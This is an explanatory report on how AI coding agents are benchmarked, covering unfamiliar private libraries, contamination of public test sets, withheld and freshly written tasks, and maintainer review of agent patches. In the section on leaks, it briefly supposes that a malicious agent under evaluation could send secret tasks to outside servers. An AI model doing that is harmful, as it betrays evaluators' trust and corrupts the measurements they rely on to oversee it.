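Companies write their own libraries for common jobs such as storing data or checking permissions. A model will have seen thousands of programs that use pandas, a public library for data tables, but none that use a company's internal equivalent. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) renamed pandas to "monkey" and changed its function names. Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, could not use the renamed library correctly from its documentation.

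Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, tested several ways of supplying the missing knowledge. They used two public libraries from 2024, ndonnx and numba-cuda, as stand-ins for private ones. The models had probably not seen either library in training. People wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda. The table shows the average share of tasks that three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) solved in one attempt.

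| Help given to the model | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 11.6% |
| Documentation found by a simple search | 19.7% | 10.5% |
| Documentation for exactly the functions needed | 40.3% | 18.7% |
| Training on the library | 42.8% | 27.8% |
| Training and exact documentation | 49.5% | 31.5% |

The simple search did not help on average because it found only 23% of the functions needed for ndonnx and 4% for numba-cuda. Exact documentation helped much more, though the models still made mistakes with functions whose descriptions they were given. For training, each model wrote practice problems and solutions from the documentation. The researchers discarded any solution that did not run, failed its tests or did not fit the problem, then trained the model on the rest.

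Most numba-cuda tasks remained unsolved even with training and documentation. Some of those failures may have little to do with unfamiliarity, because numba-cuda is for programming graphics processors, which is difficult with any library.

A modern agent would probably do better than these models, which had to write each solution without running it. One model called the function `ndonnx.where` with one argument instead of three. Python's error message lists the two missing arguments, so an agent that ran the code could have corrected the call. Stronger models may also make better use of documentation, as *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022) found in an early experiment. In the newer study, exact documentation for numba-cuda raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 5.0 points and that of Llama 3.1 70B by 8.3 points.

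### Large repositories, build tools and languages

Some large firms keep most of their code in a single repository, called a monorepo. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), two company monorepos average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source repositories. Searching for a common word in a codebase that large returns many irrelevant results, and reading them uses up the agent's turns and context window.

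Other firms spread their work over many linked repositories. Under the usual conditions Jarmak describes, each language has its own tools, no single account has access to everything, and the full tests are too slow to run on every change. An agent that can open only one repository might change a function without seeing which programs in other repositories depend on it. According to Jarmak, the assumption that results from a single-repository public benchmark carry over to such a codebase needs testing.

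Commands a model learned from public projects may not work with a company's custom build tools, which also make old tasks hard to reproduce. At Meta, command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and the code search covers only recent versions of the code. For each Harvest task, Jha and colleagues therefore removed the original change from the current codebase instead of going back to an old copy. Once later edits conflict with that removal, the task is no longer usable. A company benchmark built this way has to be rebuilt regularly, so scores from different months may cover different tasks.

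Hack, a programming language developed at Meta, accounts for more Harvest tasks than any other language. Models are trained on far less Hack than Python, which could lower their scores, but the three best models solved more than half of the tasks. Harvest does not separate the effect of the language from the effects of the other differences.

### Thin tests and unwritten conventions

An agent uses tests to check whether its change works. If a company has written few tests, the agent must write its own or submit the change unchecked. In Google's study, Passerine ran no tests in 66% of its failed attempts on human-filed bugs, compared with 13% of its successful ones. This does not prove that running tests would have made the failed attempts succeed, because an agent that cannot find the bug may not know which tests to run.

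Sparse test coverage also affects which tasks enter a benchmark. Rondon and colleagues kept a human-filed bug only if its original fix had changed a test file, and Jha and colleagues required at least one test that failed before the change. Jha and colleagues started with tens of thousands of code changes and ended with 132 tasks, although missing tests were only one reason they dropped changes. Scores on company code therefore reflect its better-tested parts and may overstate how well an agent would do in the rest.

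Unwritten conventions are a problem in open-source code too. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write tests for established open-source projects. The models were better at following repository-wide practices, such as the choice of testing framework, than at using a module's own helper functions and patterns. Such lapses probably have little effect on a resolve rate, since a change that duplicates an existing helper function can still pass every test. They would matter more in a company where code breaks if it bypasses the approved way of, for example, checking a user's permissions.

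### What context, tools and training can fix

Several of these disadvantages come from missing knowledge, which a company can supply. Many projects now include a context file, a short guide for agents on how the code is organized and how to build and test it. Over 60,000 open-source repositories have one in the AGENTS.md format, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026).

At Meta, context files written by developers raised a basic agent's solve rate by 6.4 points, or about eight Harvest tasks. The files pointed the agent to specialized tools such as test runners, and fewer sessions ran out of turns, but runs took about 32% longer. A second agent, with about three times as many tools, did better than the basic one with or without the files, and the files did not improve its results. Jha and colleagues explain that it could already find most of their contents itself.

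Alibaba's researchers saw no consistent benefit from extra documentation. On 28 tasks with relevant material available, they gave Qwen3.7-Max a list of useful locations, notes matched to the task, or general engineering documents. The average score changed by −1.5 to +0.7 points, much less than the uncertainty in each average.

Agents may work better when they receive information as they need it rather than all at the start. Alibaba's engineers changed their own agent to receive details of the relevant product area, module and functions at successive stages of a task. Its average score rose from 59.4 to 63.0 over three releases with the same model, but those releases also changed its planning and tool instructions. Some of the gain may also come from tuning to the benchmark, because the engineers had studied failures on the same 43 tasks.

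Training on a company's code also looks promising, but the evidence is indirect. In Google's bug-reproduction study, an agent using a model specialized on Google's code produced a plausible test for 28% of bugs, compared with 10% for LIBRO. The two systems differed in design as well as in model, so training alone may not explain the improvement.

A model that knew the codebase well would still face other disadvantages. Some decisions are never written down, and a large feature needs consistent changes in many places. At Alibaba, incomplete implementation and missing connections between components accounted for 72% of the credit that agents lost. Agents often wrote a component but failed to register it with the rest of the system. Better tools may reduce such errors, but an agent could not learn everything its new component must connect to from prior exposure to a similar open-source project.

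### Accurate company scores and inflated public ones

If a firm's tickets are vague and its changes are large, a model's low score on its code can be an accurate forecast, because the firm's programmers will see the same failures when they use the model. This holds only if the test tasks are typical of the firm's work and the agent has the same tools, documentation and ability to ask questions as it would in daily use.

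SWE-bench Verified measures how many short Python fixes a model can make, so failure on a 1,465-line feature at Alibaba provides almost no evidence about whether memorized fixes inflated the model's public score. The most relevant company result is the trivial set at Meta, because its tasks need only one or two changed lines, as do about a third of the tasks in Verified. Models passed over 90% of the Meta set without having seen the code. This suggests that strong models could score highly on the easiest public tasks without remembering the answers, but the evidence is weak because the Meta results were not graded with tests.

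Difficulty and exposure also overlap. Knowing Django from training helps a model on a Django benchmark, but it helps about as much at a company that builds its website with Django. That knowledge makes the public score too optimistic only for companies whose code depends on libraries the model has never seen. Remembering a particular fix, however, helps with the benchmark task and almost nowhere else.

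Even if company tasks are harder, public benchmark scores may still be inflated, since both can contribute to the gap between public and company results. An evaluator who found enough company tasks to match with public ones could run the same agent on the company tasks with and without documentation for internal libraries. If documentation closed most of the gap that remained after matching, missing knowledge of those libraries would be the likely cause.

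## Ways to keep test tasks unseen

Evaluators can keep tasks unseen by withholding them, by collecting issues that projects fixed after a model's training ended, or by writing new tasks. Each method can prevent a model from relying on a memorized fix, at least for a time. To also prevent familiarity with the repository, evaluators need code that has never been public, but tests on such code are the hardest for outsiders to check.

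| Design | Memory of the fix | Familiarity with the code | Can outsiders check the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld tasks from public projects | May remain | Remains | No |
| Withheld tasks from company code | Removed, unless tasks leak | Removed, unless code leaks | No |
| New issues from public projects | Removed until models train on them | Remains | Yes |
| New tasks, published in full | Removed until models train on them | Remains | Yes |
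| New tasks, mostly withheld | Removed, unless tasks leak | Remains | In part |

Developers can tune an agent to any of these sets if they see its scores often enough.

### Withheld tasks

*SWE-bench-secret* (Kio, 2024), an early attempt from the University of Waterloo, kept secret both its 457 tasks and the names of the three popular open-source projects they came from. Researchers submit an agent instead of downloading the tasks. Kio's system runs the agent in an isolated container, grades its changes with the usual tests and removes identifying names from the logs before returning them.

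Kio ran two agents, both using GPT-4o, on 58 of the tasks. SWE-agent solved one task (1.72%) and AutoCodeRover solved two (3.45%), compared with 18.33% and 19.00% on public benchmarks. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since two successes in 58 are consistent with a true rate of at most about 12%.

The drop is poor evidence that exposure inflated the public scores. Both agents succeeded only on tasks from 2024, which were probably too recent for the model's training data. They solved none of the 29 tasks from 2022 and 2023, which the model was more likely to have seen. Of the 29 tasks from 2024, 27 came from one project, while all the older tasks came from the other two, which may have been harder.

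Keeping Kio's task list private also could not undo earlier exposure, because the issues and fixes behind the tasks had been on GitHub all along. Withholding such a list stops developers from tuning agents to it, but a model may still have been trained on the fixes. The same is true of the held-out set in SWE-Bench Pro.

Withholding tasks protects more when the code is also private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from production codebases that the firm licensed from companies. The firm tested eight models, most in their developers' own scaffolds, and ran each eight times per task. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%, although it scored 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

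That 80-point difference does not measure exposure, because the tasks are so unlike Verified's short fixes. In one, the agent has to repair a billing service in which each business handles tax differently, some customers are exempt, and an outside tax service must price some invoices and receive a record of each sale. Ten tasks is also a very small sample. If Fable 5.1 always passed some of them and always failed the rest, the margin of error on its score would be about 30 points. Running each task eight times shows how consistent a model is on these tasks, but gives little evidence of how it would do on others.

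### How withheld tasks leak

A withheld task leaves the evaluator's control as soon as a hosted model attempts it, because the agent sends the task description and the contents of the files it reads to the provider's servers. The evaluator keeps the hidden tests and the gold patch, but a provider that stores the requests could train a later model on the task or have an engineer write a solution.

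Evaluators can ask for a contract that forbids the provider to store the requests or train on them, though they have few ways to check that the provider complies. They can run the model on their own machines, but only if its developer has released the weights. They can also replace tasks after a short period of use, which is expensive.

The agent under test could also leak the tasks. It needs a connection to its model, so a malicious agent could send the tasks elsewhere unless the evaluator blocks all other traffic.

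Scores can reveal information even if the tasks stay secret. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions of its agent on a private set, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 5.6 points above its true level. If the company reports that score, it overstates the agent's ability even though nobody has seen a task. That version's advantage would disappear on a new set of tasks.

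Jarmak describes a safeguard against this called an "iteration holdout", a set of tasks that developers never use while choosing an agent's prompts and other settings. An evaluator can also limit how often each company may submit an agent, and return only a score. Kio's system also returned logs, which help researchers understand failures but give them much more information for tuning their agents to the test.

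### New issues from public projects

A model cannot remember a fix written after its training data was collected, so the benchmarks SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep adding recent issues. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that existing benchmarks had not been updated since their release, covered few repositories and took a lot of manual work to build. They automated that work for SWE-bench-Live, which launched in May 2025 with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories and had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories a month later (SWE-bench-Live, 2025).

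SWE-rebench comes from the AI company Nebius. Its downloadable task set, Nebius' *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (2026), had 860 Python tasks in June 2026, grouped by month. The leaderboard itself, SWE-rebench (2026), shows these results for 57 tasks from February 2026:

| Model | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 62.8% |
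| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% |

These models are no longer the newest. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that a later batch of 110 tasks covers March to May, and that the benchmark is moving from small monthly updates to larger batches.

Larger batches should help, because 57 tasks are too few to rank these models. SWE-rebench lists a standard error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6, but a figure that small can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. The margin of error is about 12 points either way once the choice of tasks is included, and the top 20 entries are all within 7.3 points of each other.

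Comparing one month with another is even less reliable. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January tasks and 58.5% on the February ones, while Kimi K2 Thinking went from 43.8% to 57.4%, so the two models swapped places. Between the two months, SWE-rebench had removed its 80-step limit, dropped the worked examples from its prompt and started supplying the names of functions that some tests call. The February issues may also have been easier. The leaderboard cannot show how much each change contributed.

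The 2025 paper *SWE-rebench* compared models' results on fresh tasks with their results on Verified, and concluded that contamination may have inflated some of the Verified scores. But the fresh tasks were not matched to the Verified tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

Task dates are an imperfect safeguard against contamination. SWE-rebench flags a result as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. GPT-5.4's version is dated 5 March 2026, so every February task is older than the model. The rule is cautious, since training data usually ends some months before release, but it doesn't prevent an agent from looking up the fix during a run. By the time an issue becomes a task, its fix is already on GitHub. SWE-rebench turned off web search in Claude Code and Codex, but the coding agent Junie had no such setting. Staff checked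 by hand that Junie's runs had not relied on searches outside the task's own GitHub repository, but that repository contains the fix.

Even with a perfect date filter, many of the projects would appear in the models' training data. SymPy supplied 386 of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). In November 2025, a new SymPy issue was one of the two hardest tasks on SWE-rebench. A model trained before the fix could not have memorized it, but could still have learned which file handles simplification, which helper functions exist and how the project arranges its tests, because most of that code was years old.

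Familiarity with a repository may raise a model's score by several points. In the disguise experiment described earlier, changing the names in a repository lowered scores on Verified by 6 to 7 points. Some of that loss may have occurred because models could no longer recall memorized fixes or because the new names were confusing, but any part that came from lost familiarity reflects an advantage that models would also have on new issues from repositories they know. The February tasks came from 46 repositories, so their results depend less on any one project than Verified's do, but they still give little evidence about performance on code that no model has read.

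Fresh tasks also don't stay unseen for long. Nebius publishes its tasks, so anyone can train on them. Its researchers have also used a similar process to produce training material. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 32,000 ready-to-run tasks from over 3,600 repositories, and over 120,000 more with installation instructions. Training a model on hundreds of a project's old issues will better prepare it for new issues from the same project.

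### New tasks written for the test

Datacurve, whose audit of SWE-Bench Pro appears above, asked engineers to invent tasks for its own benchmark, DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks across 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. According to *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), these engineers are often maintainers or core contributors of the projects they write for. Epoch AI notes that the changes were never submitted to those projects, so their public histories contain no fix that a model could have memorized.

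The tests are also new, and the authors wrote them to check what the program does, not how the agent organized its code. Shi gives the example of a function that has to run a hook, which is a piece of code supplied by the user. Some hooks finish at once and others take time, so the tests call the function with each kind and check that it waits for the slow one. The tests don't depend on what the agent names its internal helper functions, which avoids the most common fault in SWE-bench Verified.

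In early October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led DeepSWE version 1.1 with scores between 71.4% and 72.3%, a difference of about one task. Each score is a configuration's average over four attempts at the full set.

DeepSWE's tasks were unseen only at first. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) has offered them for download since 30 May 2026, and the reference solutions are also public. Opus 5.5 came out that September. There is no evidence that its developer trained on the tasks, but researchers can no longer rule out that new models have been exposed to them.

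*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also uses newly written tasks, but only 24 of the 100 are public. Engineers from the network of Toptal, a company that supplies freelance experts, wrote the tasks. They could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, or any code belonging to an employer or client. Each engineer started from a recent version of a project, wrote a short request for a change and solved the task before submitting it. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines.

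The researchers then compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets. They matched repository versions and task identifiers, searched for similar wording and code, and had a language model review the closest pairs. They found no duplicates, but the search could not cover the private training sets that AI companies build or buy.

Agents earn partial credit for each requirement they meet, so the average score is not a resolve rate. The share of runs that earn full credit is closer to a resolve rate. The margins in the table reflect the choice of tasks.

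| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 ± 4.7 | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 ± 5.5 | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 ± 3.7 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 ± 4.3 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 ± 3.3 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 ± 3.7 | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 ± 3.5 | 1.0% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matches Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but scores less than half as high on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that their task design and partial credit separate models better. Partial credit cannot be the whole reason, because Opus 5.5 also leads by 23.6 points in the share of runs that earn full credit. Training on DeepSWE's published tasks, or tuning to them, could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the benchmarks. DeepSWE gives every model the same simple scaffold, while ExpertCrowd-SWE gives each model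 the kind of tools its developer trained it to use. Vrdoljak and colleagues also chose their final 100 tasks because they were difficult for leading models.

The scores cover all 100 tasks together, with no separate figures for the public and private parts. But the results for the 24 public tasks are available, so anyone can work out the private average:

private average = (100 × overall score − 24 × public average) / 76

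The models in the table ran before the benchmark's release, so any difference between their public and private scores would reflect the choice of tasks rather than exposure. The comparison becomes useful for later models. If a future model scored 70 overall and 80 on the public tasks, its private average would be about 66.8, a gap of 13.2 points. With so few public tasks, the margin of error on such a gap is about 11 points. Checking whether the gap had grown since the first models would be better, because it would largely cancel out differences in difficulty.

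The 76 private tasks are not entirely secure, because each run sent a task to a model provider. Seven models attempted every task five times, for a total of about 2,660 runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues also acknowledge that the repositories are public and that their code is probably in the models' training data, although the paper's title calls the codebases unfamiliar.

### Twin sets

The designs above are meant to produce a score on tasks the model has not seen. A matched control, or private twin, also shows how much exposure has raised the score on a particular public benchmark.

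A well-known example is GSM1k, the private arithmetic test mentioned earlier, on which some models scored up to eight points lower. Researchers at Scale AI built it in 2024 as a counterpart to GSM8k, the public set from 2021. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, and the researchers then checked that the two sets were alike in how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

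Haimes and colleagues, who built private counterparts to a question-answering benchmark the same year, used four checks to test whether the private and public sets matched. Models older than the public benchmark should score equally well on both sets. The wording of the questions should be statistically similar. Neither people nor a program trained for the task should be able to tell the sets apart.

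Figures from such studies are a poor guide to how much exposure raises coding scores. A GSM8k arithmetic problem is complete in a few sentences and has one short answer, whereas a repository task depends on hundreds of thousands of lines of code that the model may have learned well in training. Memorizing the answer also helps more in arithmetic, where the number alone earns full marks. A model that remembers part of a patch may still fail the tests, as GPT-5.2 probably would have with its misplaced username check.

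Building a twin of SWE-bench Verified would be difficult. The first of the four checks requires models from before the tasks became public as a benchmark. Verified's tasks appeared in the original SWE-bench in 2023, and models from before then solved almost none of that larger set. If a model scores 2% on two sets, one could still be much harder than the other for a better model, so evaluators would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how long the tasks take experienced programmers.

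Anyone building an unseen counterpart to SWE-bench Verified would also have to choose which kind of exposure to measure. New bugs in Django and SymPy would match the public tasks closely, but models already know both projects, so the comparison would measure only the effect of remembering particular fixes. Measuring the effect of familiarity with the projects as well would require private projects of similar size, age and quality, which are hard to find. Even with as many tasks as Verified, the difference between the two scores would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for a model that solves 60% of the tasks.

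### Private tests run by companies that sell coding tools

Some companies that sell coding tools build private tests from what their customers ask for. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, has one called CursorBench. Ganhotra notes that when Cursor announced its own model, Composer 2.5, in May 2026, it put the model's CursorBench score at the top of the announcement. Cognition, which sells coding agents, has a test called FrontierCode. AI laboratories also publish results from internal tests.

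CursorBench draws its tasks from working sessions, so it reflects the requests that Cursor's users make. A company that uses such a test to decide which model to offer also has a good reason to make it accurate.

But Cursor wants its own product to score well, and *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) objects that nobody outside the company can inspect its mix of tasks, rule out a bias towards its own agent or confirm that the results apply to other companies' users. Such a bias could arise without cheating, because people tend to give an agent the kinds of work it already does well, so tasks drawn from their sessions may favour that agent. If the company also trains its model on similar sessions, the model gets practice that its competitors do not. The score could then be accurate for Cursor's customers but misleading for everyone else.

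Outsiders can at least run the product on a test they control. On SWE-rebench's February tasks, Cursor with the earlier Composer 2 model scored 58.0%, in 20th place, and cost $0.25 per task. Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% and cost $1.12 per task. Anyone can inspect the SWE-rebench tasks, but these results do not confirm or refute a CursorBench score, which covers a different model and different work.

Companies that make seemingly independent benchmarks can have a commercial interest in the results too. Datacurve sells training data for coding models, and Shi presents DeepSWE partly as a way to show that such data works. A model trained on tasks from the same pool of authors might do especially well on DeepSWE. Tencent's benchmark uses two scaffolds, one of which is the company's own coding agent, CodeBuddy Code.

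### Secrecy and outside checking

The strongest argument for open benchmarks is that outsiders have repeatedly found serious faults in them. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, which it could do only because Scale had released them. No outsider has been able to make a similar estimate for the commercial set.

Keeping test tasks private can hide their flaws. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a private suite of 179 tasks that the researchers built from four of their organization's own codebases. When they reviewed the task descriptions, 51 needed corrections. They also know that about 30 tasks require exact internal names, which lowers scores, but they did not record which ones. They therefore can't recalculate the results without those tasks, and nobody else can because the suite is private.

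Open data also makes it possible to check a benchmark without reading every task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page offers 36,289 individual results from 68 tested systems. Outsiders can search these results for tasks that weak systems pass and strong ones fail, a sign that the tests may be faulty.

Tencent's researchers make the most complete case for openness. They released every task in their benchmark, with its tests and reference solution, so that anyone can rerun it. To limit exposure in other ways, they rewrote each request in casual language, so that an agent cannot find the original discussion by searching for the wording, and they plan to replace the tasks periodically. They can also add canary strings, unique pieces of text that make it possible to check later whether a developer's training data included the files.

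The researchers acknowledge the limits of these measures. Of the 80 coding tasks, 34 come from real changes to public projects and may be in models' training data. Replacing tasks regularly reduces exposure after release but does not prevent it. A canary string helps only if someone can examine the training data or get the model to reproduce the string, and a developer can choose to ignore it.

Public tasks can show whether a test is fair, but after a few months they can't show how a new model performs on tasks it hasn't seen. Private tasks can show that, if they don't leak and their tests are sound. An evaluator can get some of both benefits by publishing a random sample of the tasks at the start, as long as the sample is large enough to reveal common faults. ExpertCrowd-SWE partly does this with its 24 public tasks, though a sample that small could easily miss a fault that affects one task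 in 20.

An evaluator could also publish private tasks after retiring them. While the tasks were in use, it would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, which would expose any later change without revealing their contents. Once the tasks were released, outsiders could audit them and correct the old scores. This would suit tasks built from open-source code, such as SWE-Bench Pro's held-out set, but rarely company code, whose owners may never agree to publication. Tests on company code therefore need an outside auditor who can inspect the tasks in confidence.

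## From passing tests to useful work in real projects

A change can pass every test and still be unfit to merge, even when the task is unseen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that project maintainers would have merged well under half of the agents' changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Studies of everyday programming are more encouraging. At one company, developers using AI doubled their pull requests with no rise in the share later reverted. It is less clear how much of the extra code becomes useful software, since releases seem to grow much more slowly than coding activity.

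### What the tests leave out

METR's first comparison of automated and human grading, *Research Update* (2025), used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. Maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge.

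This is weaker evidence against the tests than it sounds, because only four of the 15 changes had passed them. Even if half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, four rejections in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 times.

None of those four changes came with adequate tests of its own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one got the core function wrong despite passing.

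One stdlib-js task was to write a function that cuts a section out of text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The agent's version counts the breaks between characters, adds one, and checks whether the total is zero, which is impossible. The check is harmless and no test of the function's output could detect it, but a maintainer would probably ask for its removal.

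METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make each of the four passing changes mergeable, and 42 minutes on average for all 15. By those estimates, an unmergeable change could still save a developer time. But the estimates are rough and did not come from the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have stricter standards than many companies.

### Whether maintainers would merge the changes

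For the 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by agents, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who had written each change.

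METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had already merged all 47, yet the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR takes this as a sign of how much reviewers' judgements vary, and divides the agents' results by it:

adjusted merge rate = share of agents' changes merged / 0.68

The agents' test scores averaged 34.9 points above their merge rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points above them after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Without the adjustment, maintainers would have merged about two in five of the agents' changes that passed the tests, compared with two in three of the human fixes.

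The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human fixes, their true acceptance rate could be as low as 55% or as high as 81%, which would make the adjusted gap about 16 points at the low end or 30 at the high end. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The results also depend heavily on four people's standards. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but a single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, so the effect of the project can't be separated from the effect of the reviewer.

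METR made the review easier for the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four of the passing changes from its earlier study. But each agent had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, while the human fixes were final versions, many of which had presumably improved during review. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot write mergeable code, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the remaining problems.

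METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that had failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 such changes and found valid work on only one of 27 issues. That is a lower rate than OpenAI's audit of faulty tests would suggest, but the sample is too small to contradict the audit. If strict tests reject more good work than this sample indicates, the true gap would be somewhat narrower.

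Exposure probably explains little of the gap, because both rates describe the same changes to the same well-known projects. The study covered only public projects. On a company's private code, the gap could be wider, because an agent would not know the local conventions, or narrower, because many companies have looser standards than scikit-learn.

Tests can also hide differences between models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. When graded by tests, Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human about 50 minutes half the time. Under maintainer review, that length fell to about 8 minutes. The evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates was growing is weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with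 a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

### FrontierCode

The newest model in METR's study dates from 2025. For current models, the best evidence on whether maintainers would merge a model's code comes from Cognition's FrontierCode. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The developers also listed the criteria a good solution should meet and marked as "blockers" the ones they would insist on before merging.

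A change that fails any blocker scores zero. A change that passes them all is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets, so a mergeable change with minor faults might score 0.8. A model's average score is therefore lower than the share of its changes that could be merged, unless every passing change meets all the criteria.

Programs and language models apply the criteria, and no maintainer reads the agents' changes. They run the project's tests, check that the agent has changed only what it needed to, and judge the code's style. They also run the agent's own tests on the original code, where those tests should fail if they detect the problem. If the project's tests depend on details such as function names, a language model adapts the tests to the agent's choices.

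One task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that the whole program should use to print warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. Users would see the same text either way. But the change failed a blocker because if a programmer later made the function send warnings to a file, only the first line would end up there.

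Another maintainer might have accepted it. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged. Lu and colleagues report no such human baseline for FrontierCode, so its standard may be higher than that of real projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a harder version released on 27 October. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Audits of those merged changes often found subtle problems, so some real merged changes might well fail the benchmark.

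Version 2.0 uses 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The table shows each model at its best reasoning setting.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
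| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The new version separates the models much more clearly, with 27.8 points between first and last, up from 10.7. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was level with Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but scores less than half as much as Opus 5.5 here, as it did on ExpertCrowd-SWE. That makes it more likely that DeepSWE overstates how close the two models are. Differences in scaffold may account for some of the gap, since models ran version 1.1 in several scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's own agent, Devin, according to Epoch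 AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, but its own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth in version 2.0. Outsiders cannot check the grading because Cognition has not released the tasks. The projects are public, so models may still have been trained on their code.

Models working unaided also fell short on tasks outside coding benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

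### METR's trials with developers

Most programmers choose what to delegate to an agent, correct the result and finish the job themselves. A model that rarely produces mergeable code on its own might therefore still help them a great deal, or it might waste their time.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a trial METR ran in early 2025 to measure how AI tools affect developers' speed in real projects. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

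The trial randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI, so the developers' choice of tasks cannot explain the slowdown. But the trial is poor evidence about the accuracy of SWE-bench scores, because it measured how quickly people worked, including the time they spent writing prompts, waiting and reading the model's code. The developers also had years of experience with their projects, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

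The slowdown casts doubt on the estimated repair times in METR's scoring study, which used issues from the same trial. If a person could fix an agent's change in 42 minutes instead of writing one in 1.3 hours, AI should have saved nearly half the time. Either the estimates were too optimistic, or other parts of working with AI took up the time saved.

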